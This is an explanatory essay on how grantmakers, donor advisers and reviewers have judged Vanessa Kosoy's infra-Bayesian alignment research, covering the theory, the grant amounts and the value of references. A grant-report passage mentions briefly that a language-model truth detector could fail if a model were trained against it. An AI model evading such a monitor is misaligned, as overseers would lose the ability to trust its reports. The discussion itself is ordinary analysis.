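# How funders, reviewers and academics have evaluated infra-Bayesian research

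## What infra-Bayesian research is, and what an evaluation of it could test

Infra-Bayesianism is a mathematical theory of how an agent can learn and make decisions when it cannot reduce its uncertainty to a single probability distribution. An agent here is any system that takes actions, receives observations and collects reward. Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel have developed the theory since 2020 as a contribution to AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend. They started from imprecise probability, an established academic field that represents uncertainty by sets of distributions, and applied it to reinforcement learning, the study of agents that learn from reward. Most of the work appeared as long technical posts on two linked discussion sites, LessWrong and the AI Alignment Forum. No journal or conference published any of it until mid-2025,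 so funders and other outsiders had to judge its quality in other ways.

Infra-Bayesianism is part of a wider programme that Kosoy calls the learning-theoretic agenda, which aims to develop a mathematical theory of agents strong enough to support proofs about their safety. Kosoy (2023) remarked in *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* that people often conflate the two. An opinion about one is not necessarily an opinion about the other.

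### Why Bayesian guarantees need a true hypothesis

A Bayesian learner starts with a set of hypotheses, each a full probabilistic description of the environment, and a prior that gives each hypothesis a weight. It updates the weights as observations come in. The standard guarantees for this procedure assume realizability, meaning that the true environment is among the hypotheses. If the prior gives the true hypothesis any positive weight, a theorem of Blackwell and Dubins implies that the learner's predictions about what will happen under its current policy converge to the truth.

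If the prior gives the true environment no weight, it is misspecified and the theorem does not apply. How much this matters varies. *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment* (Gelb, 2025) illustrates this with a learner that predicts coin flips. The learner assumes that the flips are independent, that the coin has a fixed unknown bias, and that all biases are equally likely. After h heads in n flips, it gives the next head a probability of (h + 1)/(n + 2). If the flips actually alternate between heads and tails, the forecast settles at 1/2, which misses the pattern but is the best approximation available to this learner. If the flips instead come in blocks that double in length (one head, two tails, four heads, eight tails and so on), the learner has seen five heads after the first seven flips and gives heads a probability of 6/9, just before eight tails in a row. It makes the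 same mistake at the end of every block, and each time it takes longer to recover.

Gelb gives two reasons why an agent cannot avoid this by including every possible environment in its prior. First, the no-free-lunch theorems rule out learning from a completely unrestricted set of hypotheses. Second, an agent cannot work with a hypothesis more computationally complex than itself, and the real world contains the agent, the hardware it runs on and possibly other, larger agents. In an interview for the AI safety podcast AXRP, *Infra-Bayesianism with Vanessa Kosoy* (Filan, 2021), Kosoy gave another version of the second argument, that an agent that received a perfect prediction of its own next action could do the opposite.

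A reader of Gelb's post doubted that complexity is the real obstacle. The reader argued that a learner may be able to tell two functions apart by asking about one easy case where they differ, even if it can't compute either function in general. Another participant accepted the example but thought it contrived. This participant argued that realizability fails anyway, because nobody could write down a class of hypotheses that is feasible to learn and also contains an exact description of the universe.

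Appel, who posts as Diffractor, and Kosoy acknowledged in *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence* (2020) that learning theorists have results that don't require realizability. Those results mostly concern prediction from data. Appel and Kosoy found few for reinforcement learning, where the agent's actions affect what it sees next. Even for Bayesian prediction, the best result they found required the environment to be ergodic, which roughly means that it settles into a stable statistical pattern.

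### Sets of distributions and guaranteed reward

An infra-Bayesian hypothesis can describe part of the world and leave the rest open. Kosoy's example in the interview is an endless sequence of bits. An agent might suspect that every even-numbered bit is zero and have no idea about the others. Its hypothesis is then the set of all probability distributions under which the even bits are certain to be zero. When Filan asked why a Bayesian could not average over that set, Kosoy answered that the average is itself a single distribution, so it commits the agent to definite probabilities for the odd bits, which may follow a pattern too complex for the agent to compute. An infra-Bayesian agent holds many such sets, with a prior over them. If the true distribution is in one of the sets, the agent can learn that and use it without learning which distribution is the true one.

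The formal version is clearest in a bandit problem, in which an agent repeatedly chooses one of several options, called arms, and observes an outcome. Kosoy (2025), in *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits*, defines a credal set as a set of probability distributions that is convex (it contains every mixture of its members) and closed (it contains its limit points). A hypothesis assigns a credal set to each arm. An arm's worst-case expectation is the lowest expected reward under any distribution in its credal set, and the agent prefers the arm with the highest worst-case expectation. The actual distribution may change in any way from round to round, as though an adversary picked it, provided it stays inside the set. Kosoy treats this adversary mainly as a metaphor for features of the world that are too hard to model.

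Suppose a coin's chance of heads lies somewhere between 0.3 and 0.6. The agent can bet on heads, bet on tails or accept a sure payment of 0.35, and a winning bet pays 1. In the worst case, a bet on heads is worth 0.3 and a bet on tails is worth 0.4, since the chance of heads could be as low as 0.3 or as high as 0.6. The agent therefore bets on tails.

A Bayesian who spread belief evenly over the interval would value the two bets at 0.45 and 0.55 and would also choose tails. If the sure payment rises to 0.5, the Bayesian still bets on tails, but the infra-Bayesian agent takes the payment. The infra-Bayesian values add up to 0.7, although someone who held both bets would be certain to collect 1. The missing 0.3 is the width of the interval, the part of the uncertainty to which the agent assigns no probability.

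A learner that doesn't know the credal sets in advance has to find out which hypothesis holds, and regret measures how much reward it gives up while doing so. The benchmark is the best reward per round that an agent could guarantee if it knew the credal sets, multiplied by the number of rounds. Regret is that benchmark minus the lowest expected total to which an adversary could hold the learner. With the coin, the benchmark over 100 rounds is 100 × 0.4 = 40. A learner that bets on heads for ten rounds and then switches to tails is guaranteed an expected total of 10 × 0.3 + 90 × 0.4 = 39, so its regret is 1. If the chance of heads stayed at 0.3 throughout, always betting on tails would earn 70 on average, but the benchmark would still be 40. Kosoy describes this as a weaker notion of regret than the usual one for adversarial problems, which compares the learner with the best fixed choice in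 hindsight. A regret bound is a proved limit on how fast regret can grow with the number of rounds. If regret grows more slowly than the number of rounds, the average shortfall per round shrinks towards zero.

An infradistribution generalises the credal set by attaching two numbers to each distribution. One is a scaling factor for how likely the agent's present situation was beforehand, and the other is a constant for the expected reward from situations that did not occur. These numbers let an agent update on what it observes and still follow the plan it would have chosen in advance, which credal sets alone do not allow.

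Kosoy and Appel also apply the theory to decision problems in which something in the environment predicts what the agent will do. The best known is Newcomb's problem, where a predictor has put a million dollars in a box only if it predicted that the agent would take that box alone and leave a second box containing a thousand dollars. In what they call the Nirvana trick, the hypothesis includes every prediction the predictor might have made, and any action that falsifies the prediction brings infinite reward. An agent that plans for the worst case can then disregard false predictions, because infinite reward is never the worst case, and it takes only the first box. Kosoy told Filan that the trick can fail when the outcome depends on what the agent would do in a situation that has probability zero.

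### People, organisations and dates

Kosoy worked in software engineering for more than 15 years and turned to alignment research about five years before the 2021 interview. When interviewed, she was a research associate at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit that has long worked on the theory of AI alignment. According to her LessWrong profile, she is now research lead at CORAL, the Computational Rational Agents Laboratory, and director of AI research at ALTER, the Association for Long Term Existence and Resilience, an Israeli research and advocacy organisation. The profile also lists her as a doctoral student in Shay Moran's group at the Technion, the technical university in Haifa. *Mathematical theory of bounded learning agents*, an undated funding proposal by Kosoy, lists CORAL's team as herself and Appel.

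The profile adds that her doctoral research is the same as her work for CORAL and ALTER. Judgements that name Kosoy, ALTER's mathematical work or CORAL may therefore concern the same work, so favourable write-ups under different names are not necessarily independent findings.

Appel and Kosoy began the forum sequence in August 2020, after five months of joint work. By their account, Kosoy originated almost all of the ideas and theorems, while Appel wrote everything up and filled out the proof sketches. The sequence replaced Kosoy's earlier posts on what she had called incomplete models. In November 2021 Kosoy posted infra-Bayesian physicalism, which extends the theory to agents that reason about a physical world they are part of. She discussed it at length with Filan (2022) in *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy*.

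Formal academic output came later. Kosoy released her master's thesis, *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits*, in May 2024. She submitted a paper of the same title to the *Journal of Machine Learning Research* that November, and the journal published it in July 2025. There are also two conference papers, Appel and Kosoy's *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making*, first released in April 2025, and Kosoy's *Ambiguous Online Learning*, in the proceedings of the 2026 Conference on Learning Theory.

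Appel and Kosoy no longer recommend their 2020 forum sequence as an introduction because its notation is obsolete, although it still contains results that appear nowhere else. They send newcomers to Gelb's *Fundamentals of Infra-Bayesianism* (2025), a sequence that MIRI commissioned and Gelb continued at CORAL. The date of an evaluation therefore matters, because a reviewer in 2021 or 2022 had only the older posts to rely on.

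### Four questions an evaluator could ask

When Appel and Kosoy introduced the theory, they called it "a new, large, and unusually tractable vein of research". This claims both originality and mathematical promise, and outside opinions of the work often combine such claims too. It helps to separate at least four questions: whether the proofs are correct, whether the results are new, whether they are important mathematics, and whether they help AI alignment. A person well placed to answer one of these may have little to offer on the others.

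Correctness is the narrowest of the four, and the only one on which all competent judges should eventually agree. A checker needs to know the relevant mathematics and follow every step, but doesn't need a view about AI. The 2020 sequence uses measure theory, topology and convex analysis, so a mathematician from outside machine learning could check it. The bandit paper would be more familiar to a learning theorist. Checking either would take considerable work. LessWrong's *Infra-Bayesianism* index lists five posts of proofs from August 2020 with a combined reading time of 153 minutes, which can hardly include the time needed to check them.

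A reviewer who has checked every proof may still not know whether someone else proved the same result decades ago. Kosoy told Filan that she had only vaguely heard of imprecise probability when she had the idea. She said the main novelty was the link to reinforcement learning, together with the generalisation beyond credal sets. Specialists in imprecise probability are well placed to judge whether the generalised objects are new. The novelty of the regret bounds is better judged by researchers in bandits, robust reinforcement learning and learning in games, who have studied closely related problems.

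A correct and original theorem can still be minor. Experienced mathematicians and learning theorists have to judge its importance, by considering which problems the field needs to solve and whether the result opens up others. They may reasonably disagree, and may change their minds once they see what others build on it. They can form a view without considering alignment, since Kosoy motivates the journal paper with a city's traffic lights and with a patient who has one symptom that doctors cannot predict. Elegance also counts towards importance. In a later retrospective on the 2020 sequence, one of its two authors reported that the Nirvana trick had begun as a "weird hack that happens to work" and now followed directly from a cleaner statement of the theory. Mathematicians take that kind of improvement as a sign of depth, though this report comes from an interested party.

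The hardest question to assign to an evaluator is whether the work helps alignment. Kosoy has given several reasons to expect that it will. The theory might clarify what it means to learn in a world one cannot fully describe, and it bears on agents that are part of their environment or that reason about themselves. Any formal guarantee for a real system would also have to hold when realizability fails. The CORAL proposal goes further and predicts that the group's theory will eventually allow formal proofs that particular alignment protocols work under well-defined assumptions.

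Much work remains between the existing theorems and such a proof. In the journal paper, Kosoy leaves it to future work to extend the results from bandits to reinforcement learning and to determine how much computation the learning requires. When she posted her thesis, Kosoy wrote that its regret bounds helped in "solidifying our confidence that infra-Bayesianism is a viable approach". The bounds do give some support for that view, since a theory whose hypotheses no agent could learn would be of little use. But a referee can confirm the bounds without endorsing the hope that the approach will work in practice. To assess that hope, an evaluator needs enough mathematics to see what the theorems assume and enough knowledge of how developers build and train AI systems to judge whether those assumptions could hold. Few people have both, and no academic field trains people in both.

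## What grantmakers and donor advisers wrote about it

From 2020 onwards, funders had to decide whether to pay for Kosoy's research without waiting for someone who knew both the mathematics and the practice of AI development. They often had to decide within weeks, alongside many other applications. Oliver Habryka, a grantmaker, and Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer who advises donors on where to give, backed the research and published their reasons. Both acknowledged that they had not studied the theory in depth.

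### The Long-Term Future Fund's first grant

The Long-Term Future Fund makes grants to people and projects it expects to improve humanity's long-run prospects, many of them in AI safety. In November 2020, three months after the forum sequence began, it awarded Kosoy $100,000. According to its report on that round, *November 2020* (2020), the money was for creating a mathematical theory of artificial general intelligence and its alignment, based on the learning-theoretic agenda. This was the largest of the ten grants in the regular round and made up 28% of the total.

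Habryka, who evaluated the application, wrote that he had not had the chance to fully understand the agenda and had relied mainly on references. Researchers at MIRI and at the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), then part of the University of Oxford, gave strongly positive references, as did a few independent researchers. Habryka reported that not all of them considered the agenda the most promising direction in alignment, but almost all thought it was worth pursuing and that Kosoy should be funded to pursue it. He did not name them or say whether any had worked through the proofs.

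Habryka had benefited from Kosoy's other research, on quantilization, in which an agent picks at random from its better options instead of always taking the best one, and on inverse reinforcement learning, which infers an agent's goals from its behaviour. He also praised her critiques of other alignment researchers, including her contributions to LessWrong's 2018 review of its own articles. He had plenty of her writing to judge by, since he leads the organisation that runs LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, where she had by then written dozens of posts and hundreds of comments. His assessment is reasonable evidence about her judgement and her grasp of the field, but it has little bearing on infra-Bayesianism, which he did not mention by name.

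Even so, Habryka called this the grant he was "most excited about" in the round, partly because he had found few researchers in the area who excited him. He considered technical work on AI risk one of the most valuable things to fund, but most people struggled to make any headway on it. He thought Kosoy's research addressed the core problems of alignment and could open up further lines of work. He was enthusiastic about Kosoy and what the agenda was attempting, but he made no claim about any theorem.

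Outside opinions were a normal part of the fund's work, but Habryka offered no first-hand opinion of the learning-theoretic agenda comparable to those some other evaluators gave of proposals in the same round. Asya Bergal, for instance, asked several AI safety researchers about Lee Sharkey's proposal to monitor the internal processes of AI agents as they run, but also looked at some of Sharkey's preliminary research and found it interesting.

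### The second grant

*April 2023* (Bergal, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) lists another $100,000 for Kosoy, with a decision date of April 2023. The grant covered half of a two-year stipend and MIRI paid the other half, so the full stipend was about $100,000 a year. The fund again published Habryka's reasons, which were more guarded this time.

He called his view of the quality of Kosoy's work "primarily indirect" and said that he had engaged relatively little with the agenda. The work was technically dense, and he had found nobody who could explain it to him fairly simply. He again cited a decent number of positive references, and comments by Kosoy in other discussions that suggested a deep understanding of the alignment problem. He tried to predict what the research would achieve, but warned that he did not much trust his predictions because he was deferring so heavily to others.

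Habryka guessed that the research would expose confusions and mistaken assumptions in how people expect machine intelligence to work. Clearing these up, which he called "Deconfusion Research", would help researchers choose among the many possible approaches to alignment. This hope is more modest than Kosoy's own, since the grant could be useful even if the theory never led to a proof that an alignment protocol works.

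Habryka had heard that Filan's podcast interview with Kosoy was a better starting point than earlier material, but said that it had not yet come out when he evaluated the grant. However, both of Filan's interviews with Kosoy came out well before April 2023. Habryka may have been recalling his 2020 evaluation, or he may have begun the new one long before the decision date. If he was recalling 2020, the two write-ups could rest largely on the same references.

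Elsewhere in the report, Thomas Larsen discussed one team's technical plans in much more detail. The team wanted to extend a method that looks in a language model's internal activity for a signal of whether a statement is true. Larsen thought the method might slightly improve monitoring but would fail if developers trained a model against the detector. He also commented on two of the team's proposed extensions. Another researcher could dispute any of these points, but an outsider has much less to dispute in Habryka's case for Kosoy, because it depends on what unnamed people told him.

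A grant from Habryka did not imply that he agreed with the research direction, either. In the same report, he wrote that he disagreed quite strongly with the direction of most of Alexander Turner's alignment research, yet he ranked the grants to Turner among the best the fund had made in recent years. He had followed Turner's work closely enough to say which parts had surprised him and which he found unexciting, but he could not discuss Kosoy's work in such detail.

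The fund's workload helps to explain this. It made 327 grants in the sixteen months that the report covers, and by early 2023 it was receiving about 90 applications a month. A manager could hardly have spent the days or weeks needed to check one applicant's proofs. Kosoy's renewal did come when funding was tighter. The fund had raised its standards at the end of 2022, and estimated that the new bar would have excluded 28% of the grants it made earlier that year. The size of the grant is weaker evidence of the evaluator's enthusiasm, because the fund's rule of thumb was to offer roughly 70% of what a person could earn in industry.

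In July 2022 the fund also gave Viktoria Malyasova $4,400 to study infra-Bayesianism before she joined SERI MATS, a programme that pairs new alignment researchers with mentors. The fund published a one-line description of the grant but gave no reasons for making it.

### MIRI's support, and a donor guide that left the work out

MIRI paid half of the stipend, had Kosoy as a research associate and commissioned Gelb's introductory sequence. In its summary of its work in 2020, MIRI named infra-Bayesianism and Scott Garrabrant's Cartesian frames as its two most interesting pieces of public research. Cartesian frames are a mathematical model of an agent's choices and its environment.

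MIRI specialised in this kind of theory, so its researchers could probably follow the mathematics better than most funders, which gives its opinion some weight. But MIRI was praising its own associate's work, and the Long-Term Future Fund had already heard MIRI's good opinion through the references, so the two funders' support is not fully independent.

MIRI later stopped funding Kosoy and Appel's agenda. In the 2024 edition of his donor guide, *The Big Nonprofits Post*, Mowshowitz wrote that the agenda now had to stand on its own after MIRI's "refocus". His account attributes the loss of funding to a change in MIRI's priorities and does not suggest that MIRI had come to think less of the mathematics.

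Another guide for donors, an annual review of AI safety organisations, did not mention infra-Bayesianism in its 2020 or 2021 edition. When Kosoy asked why in the comments, the reviewer conceded that the work did seem to be affiliated with MIRI and so perhaps belonged in the review, and offered to add it later if time allowed. A further comment cited MIRI's praise for the work in its own summary of 2020.

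The omission looks like an oversight. Nothing in the reply suggests that the reviewer had read the theory and judged it inadequate. The reviewer compared each organisation's output with its budget, and could easily have missed two authors posting on a forum, one of them under a pseudonym. The reviewer had also apologised in advance for overlooking useful work.

### How the S-Process turns opinions into grants

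In 2025 CORAL received its own grant through the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which organises the evaluation of applications on behalf of donors, chiefly the philanthropist Jaan Tallinn. It uses a method called the S-Process, short for "Simulation Process".

Evaluators called recommenders estimate how much good each additional dollar would do at each applicant organisation, then discuss the applications and revise their estimates. The donor decides how much weight to give each recommender, and an algorithm allocates the money. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (2023) described this as the recommenders taking turns to hand out funds, each according to their own estimates. The donor can then adjust the result.

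A hypothetical example shows how this differs from averaging. Suppose Ana and Ben each direct $100,000, and the only applicants are a small theory group and a large laboratory. Ana values the first $50,000 for the theory group at 10 points per dollar and anything beyond that at 2. Ben values the theory group at zero. Both value the laboratory at 6 points per dollar. Ana gives $50,000 to each applicant, while Ben gives everything to the laboratory. If they had averaged their ratings, the theory group would have scored at most 5 points per dollar and received nothing.

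The Survival and Flourishing Fund intends this effect. It explained in its *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) that the system tends to favour projects that at least one recommender is excited to fund, and that the grants do not especially represent the group's "average" opinion. A grant is therefore good evidence that at least one recommender was enthusiastic, but weaker evidence of what the others thought.

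The enthusiast may not have examined the work closely either. Mowshowitz (2025), a recommender in that year's round, wrote in *The Big Nonprofits Post 2025* that he had put in well over the required hours and still could not seriously investigate every promising application. He wrote that substantial reliance on heuristics was inevitable.

### What CORAL and ALTER received

The 2025 round had twelve recommenders, six in a Main Track and three each in a Freedom Track and a Fairness Track. Of CORAL's $140,000, $71,000 came from the Freedom Track, $47,000 from the Main Track, nothing from the Fairness Track, and $22,000 from the "Synthetic Mean Recommender", a simulated evaluator that averages all the recommenders' estimates. Many organisations in the round received nothing from the simulated evaluator, so CORAL's $22,000 suggests that its support was somewhat broader than one enthusiastic recommender.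 Recommenders could also publicly dissociate themselves from a grant. At least one did so for each of two other organisations, but none did for CORAL.

The fund did not explain these sums or say which recommenders had favoured CORAL. Mowshowitz was one of the three recommenders on the Freedom Track, which supplied half of the money. Malo Bourgon and Nate Soares, both of MIRI, were on the Main Track. CORAL's grant may therefore partly reflect the same views as Mowshowitz's published recommendation and MIRI's earlier good opinion.

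ALTER, where Kosoy directs AI research, has received more money than CORAL and over a longer period. The table combines the Survival and Flourishing Fund's cumulative list of grants with its announcements for 2023 and 2025.

| Round | Recipient | Total | Terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| First half of 2022 | ALTER | $400,000 | General support |
| Second half of 2023 | ALTER | $339,900 | General support, through Lightspeed Grants: $316,900 in a first tranche and $23,000 in a second |
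| 2025 | ALTER | $82,000 | General support: $60,000 awarded in advance and $22,000 dependent on matching donations |
| 2025 | CORAL | $140,000 | General support: $50,000 awarded in advance and $90,000 afterwards |

For the 2023 round, the cumulative list has only $23,000 for ALTER, while the announcement has $339,900 from Lightspeed Grants and nothing from the S-Process itself. Lightspeed was a separate programme with its own recommenders, and Tallinn was its largest donor. According to the announcement's footnotes, Lightspeed awarded the money in two tranches. Subtracting the first from the total leaves $23,000, so the figure in the cumulative list is the second tranche and is already included in the $339,900.

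The zero from the S-Process was not necessarily a rejection. Lightspeed set its amounts first, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund included them in its own calculation to avoid overfunding organisations that had applied to both programmes.

In 2025 all of ALTER's $82,000 came from the Freedom Track. Of this, $60,000 was a "speculation grant", an advance that the fund makes before a round ends and then deducts from the final recommendation. To claim the other $22,000, ALTER had to raise the same amount from other donors by the end of March 2026. The algorithm also boosted organisations that agreed to take some of their money on such matching terms, so ALTER's total partly reflects the terms it accepted.

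The total also depended on the size of the fund's budget. The Survival and Flourishing Fund simulated larger budgets and reported the results in *Further Funding Opportunities Based on the SFF-2025 S-Process Round* (2025). In the simulations, an extra $5 million would have brought ALTER another $10,000, and an extra $15 million another $260,000.

None of ALTER's grants was a judgment on infra-Bayesianism. Mowshowitz described ALTER's focus as AI safety and biological risk in Israel, named David Manheim as its leader, and gave it an entry separate from CORAL's. Some of the general support may have paid for Kosoy's research, but the published figures do not break it down. The grants that name Kosoy or CORAL total $340,000, made up of two $100,000 grants from the Long-Term Future Fund and CORAL's $140,000. ALTER's total $821,900, including the conditional part. Adding the two totals would greatly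 exaggerate how much money funders knowingly gave to support the theory.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund lists no grants to CORAL or ALTER from its main rounds of 2024 and 2026. It doesn't explain why organisations are absent. CORAL and ALTER may not have applied, or the recommenders may have preferred other applicants. The fund also announced three themed rounds in 2026. MIRI is missing from the 2026 main list too, although the fund had recommended about $1.6 million for it the year before.

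### Mowshowitz's "High" confidence

Mowshowitz's 2025 guide is the most recent of these assessments to include reasons. He gave CORAL a confidence level of "High" and put its funding need at "Medium" (roughly $250,000 to $2 million). He thought the work worth continuing "even if the progress isn't what one might hope". He wished he had time to study theoretical questions of this kind in depth, but said he had "made a triage decision not to".

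Mowshowitz defined the rating as a judgement about giving rather than about the research. High confidence meant he had enough information to be confident that the organisation was at least a good pick. Low confidence was still high praise, since most organisations would not have made the guide at all. He left out, without comment, any organisation he thought a poor choice even within its own field, so readers cannot compare CORAL's entry with negative ones.

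The guide lists CORAL under mathematics, decision theory and agent foundations (the mathematical study of what agents are and how they reason). Mowshowitz thought that artificial general intelligence would probably grow out of large language models, but that humanity's chances would be better with a design that was easier to direct. He considered work on such alternatives worthwhile, even if the median outcome was too little progress to matter, because few people were attempting it and real progress would be extremely valuable. He also worried about people "doing decision theory into the void", where nobody reads their papers or acts differently because of them.

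That argument applies to every group in the category and does not depend on anything specific to infra-Bayesianism. Mowshowitz applied it generously, giving High ratings even to groups he thought were unlikely to succeed. He called the work of Orthogonal, another small group in the field, a long shot, and he thought the Topos Institute's efforts would probably come to nothing.

Mowshowitz could also have given CORAL its rating without any technical examination. In the same category, he gave a Low rating to Focal, a group at Carnegie Mellon University that studies how autonomous AI agents might cooperate. He had carried out a technical analysis of Focal, which left him unconvinced that the group was getting anywhere interesting enough, though he had little confidence in that conclusion. CORAL might have fared better or worse under the same scrutiny.

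Elsewhere in the guide, Mowshowitz cited high praise from Kosoy and two other researchers as a reason to support Timaeus, a group that studies the inner workings of neural networks. He admitted that he was not good at evaluating papers directly. Habryka had also been impressed by Kosoy's reviews of other researchers. Both men were more willing to assess or rely on her judgement than to assess her mathematics.

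In the 2024 edition, Mowshowitz gave the work the same ratings and assessed it in the same words, including the remark about triage. He listed it under a different name, the ALTER Project (for "Affiliate Learning-Theoretic Employment and Resources"), which is easy to confuse with the Israeli organisation. The 2024 entry links to Kosoy's agenda and a status update, while the 2025 entry gives contact details for donors.

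The 2025 edition contains new evidence for some other research groups. Mowshowitz raised the Alignment of Complex Systems group from Medium to High after it published new work that he liked, and he cited 2025 research by Sam Eisenstat, another theorist in CORAL's category. He added no new evidence for CORAL and did not mention Kosoy's July 2025 journal paper, so his second endorsement adds little to his 2024 one.

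## How far references and commissioned reviews can replace reading the work

Habryka relied mainly on references when he recommended Kosoy's first grant, and Mowshowitz recommended her group after deciding not to study the theory in depth. This can be reasonable, because a funder who cannot follow a proof may still learn a good deal from people who can. But it works only if those people understand the research well enough to judge its quality, they report what they really think, and their mistakes are at least partly independent, so that they are unlikely to all be wrong together.

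### What three references are worth

Suppose a funder initially thinks a research programme has a 0.3 probability of being good, which is odds of 3 to 7. Three referees then praise it, and each is twice as likely to praise good work as bad work. If the referees make their mistakes independently, each reference doubles the odds, so they rise to 24 to 7, a probability of about 0.77. If all three are repeating one opinion, the odds double only once, to 6 to 7, a probability of about 0.46.

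Referees can agree and still be independent. Two people who each read the proofs and found them sound count as two opinions, but as little more than one if both took their view from the same colleague or would miss the same error.

A funder usually can't tell whether referees reached their views independently or are echoing one another, and this uncertainty makes favourable references much weaker evidence. Say each referee would praise good work 80% of the time and bad work 40% of the time, and the funder thinks there is an even chance that two of them are echoing the third. Three favourable references then raise the probability that the work is good to only 55%, which is closer to the figure for echoing referees than to the figure for independent ones. Unanimous praise is more likely when referees echo one another, so hearing it raises the chance that they are doing so from 50% to about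 72%.

Politeness reduces the value of references even more in this example. If referees praise good work 90% of the time but also praise bad work 80% of the time, three independent favorable references raise the funder's probability that the work is good only from 0.3 to 0.38. Praise from referees who cannot tell good work from bad would not change that probability.

### How well Kosoy's referees fit the argument

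It is unclear how many of Habryka's referees understood infra-Bayesianism. He asked about the learning-theoretic agenda in the autumn of 2020, when the forum sequence was about three months old, so some referees may have been judging Kosoy's earlier work. Few other people could have refereed the work instead. In March 2022 the mathematician Morgan Rogers shared with category theorists an advertisement for someone to write teaching materials about the theory. In *Infrabayesianism*, Rogers (2022) explained that AI safety had a few very advanced mathematical frameworks that few people could follow. He hoped to learn this one eventually, and thought category theorists might be able to spot flaws in its abstractions.

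Some evidence suggests that the referees were candid. Habryka did not publish their names, which makes it easier to be frank, and he reported that some of them preferred other directions in alignment. But the referees from MIRI were assessing an associate of their own institute.

Independence is the hardest of the three conditions to meet in a field this small. The people who can judge one theorist's work are often theorists who need references themselves. For example, Mowshowitz cited Kosoy's praise in his case for funding Timaeus. Nothing suggests that anyone at Timaeus vouched for her in return, and academic specialists routinely review one another's work. Still, researchers who read the same forums and talk to the same colleagues are likely to share assumptions, such as that AI safety needs a mathematical theory of agents.

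How much references' shared assumptions matter depends on what the funder wants to know. Someone who wrongly believes that agent theory is the key to alignment can still notice a missing step in a proof. But their opinion on whether the theory will help alignment depends directly on that belief, as do the opinions of everyone who shares it. Habryka's references mostly addressed whether the agenda was worth pursuing, the question on which shared assumptions do the most harm.

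### The dispute over who should judge research grants

In a forum discussion about the Long-Term Future Fund's new team, a commenter called Dunja raised a more general objection and disagreed with Matt Fallshaw, then the fund's chair, about what qualifies someone to evaluate research. Fallshaw had followed the field for more than ten years, had sat on MIRI's board and was spending nearly half his time on MIRI projects. He had chosen the team partly for its intelligence, knowledge and connections, and said it would consult outside experts whenever it lacked the knowledge to assess a grant.

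Dunja replied that only researchers with a track record in the relevant field could assess a research proposal, and gave the example of a project to develop a vaccine. Besides liking the goal, a reviewer would need to know whether the methods could achieve it, and whether the applicants had overlooked existing methods or another team already working on the problem. Dunja suspected that the fund was judging applicants by how trustworthy and enthusiastic they seemed.

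Another participant pointed out that no university offers a doctorate in safeguarding the long-term future. Dunja answered that the right expert depends on the project, and that the fund's managers could act like journal editors, who don't need to be able to judge every manuscript but do need to know whom to ask. Dunja added that the managers could put narrow methodological questions to academics unsympathetic to the cause, which would limit the effect of any bias.

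Putting narrow questions to outside specialists suits infra-Bayesianism fairly well, because experts in learning theory or imprecise probability could answer them and would be less likely to share the assumptions of Kosoy's colleagues. Fallshaw's reliance on connections offers less independence, because by his own account the team's contacts included likely grantees as well as advisers.

In a separate exchange, a commenter told one of the fund's managers that academic reviewers of a published paper have several advantages over a fund. The work already exists, whereas a grant proposal describes work that may never appear. More people examine it, over a longer time, and some of them are very senior. The commenter did not conclude that the fund should copy academia, because scientists often fail to recognise important work even with these advantages. As evidence, the commenter cited a list of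 34 cases in which reviewers had rejected research that later won a Nobel Prize. The commenter argued that a fund that hurriedly guesses what other people will consider good work is likely to follow the herd and miss unconventional researchers.

The manager was more worried about funding poor work, since capable people may avoid a young field that looks amateurish. But the fund had deliberately chosen managers with different views, and it gave considerable weight to one manager's strong enthusiasm. It had made many grants that at least one manager would have rejected. This policy protects unusual proposals such as Kosoy's from a cautious majority. It also means that a grant may depend on one person's judgement, and in her case that person was deferring to others.

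### When a funder only needs a good bet

One answer to Dunja is that a funder only has to decide whether the chance of success justifies the cost, not establish that the research is good. The Center on Long-Term Risk, which is concerned with the risk that advanced AI will cause suffering on a vast scale, has made a grant on this basis. According to its *CLR Fund*, the fund's managers disagreed about the merit of Michael Wellman's research on bargaining between artificial agents, but concluded that it was "a bet worth taking" and gave the University of Michigan $251,060.

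The earlier example shows when this reply works. Suppose a $100,000 grant would produce $1 million in benefits if the research is good and nothing otherwise. The funder should make the grant if the probability of success is above 0.1. The starting probability of 0.3 already exceeds that, so the funder hardly needs the references. If success would be worth only $200,000, the probability has to exceed 0.5. It does if the referees are independent (0.77), but not if they are repeating one opinion (0.46).

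So the reply is a good defence of cheap grants with a very large possible benefit, which is how most funders of AI safety see their work. It is a weaker defence of not asking an expert, because a specialist might discover in a day that someone had already proved the main result, and a day of a specialist's time costs little compared with $100,000. A funder who reasons this way may also support research that it expects to fail, so outsiders should not read the grant as a sign that the research is probably good.

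### Open Philanthropy's commissioned reviews of MIRI

In 2016 Open Philanthropy, a much larger funder, used the more thorough method of paying academics to read MIRI's research. Open Philanthropy, then a joint project of the foundation Good Ventures and the charity evaluator GiveWell, had to decide how much to give MIRI and found its research especially hard to evaluate. The reviews predate infra-Bayesianism by four years and so do not assess it, but they are a useful precedent because MIRI's research was also highly theoretical, mostly outside academia and aimed at a problem that few specialists had considered.

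MIRI selected five results from the previous 18 months. At Open Philanthropy's request, it favoured work by newer staff, to show what more hiring might achieve. Four results concerned logical uncertainty, which is uncertainty about facts that follow from what one already knows but take too long to work out, such as a very distant digit of pi. The fifth concerned computer systems that reason about systems like themselves. One of the papers was an unfinished draft by Kosoy on "optimal predictors", a way of defining good estimates under logical uncertainty.

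Open Philanthropy hired eight outside reviewers, seven of them computer science professors and one a graduate student. It also had four technical advisers: Paul Christiano, Jacob Steinhardt, Christopher Olah and Dario Amodei. Two advisers and one or two outside reviewers read each of the four written papers. The remaining result, on a method called logical induction, was confidential and not yet written up, so MIRI presented it in person to Christiano and Daniel Dewey, an Open Philanthropy programme officer. Dewey also spent about 100 hours trying to understand the agenda, and the staff and advisers met for a full day to compare impressions.

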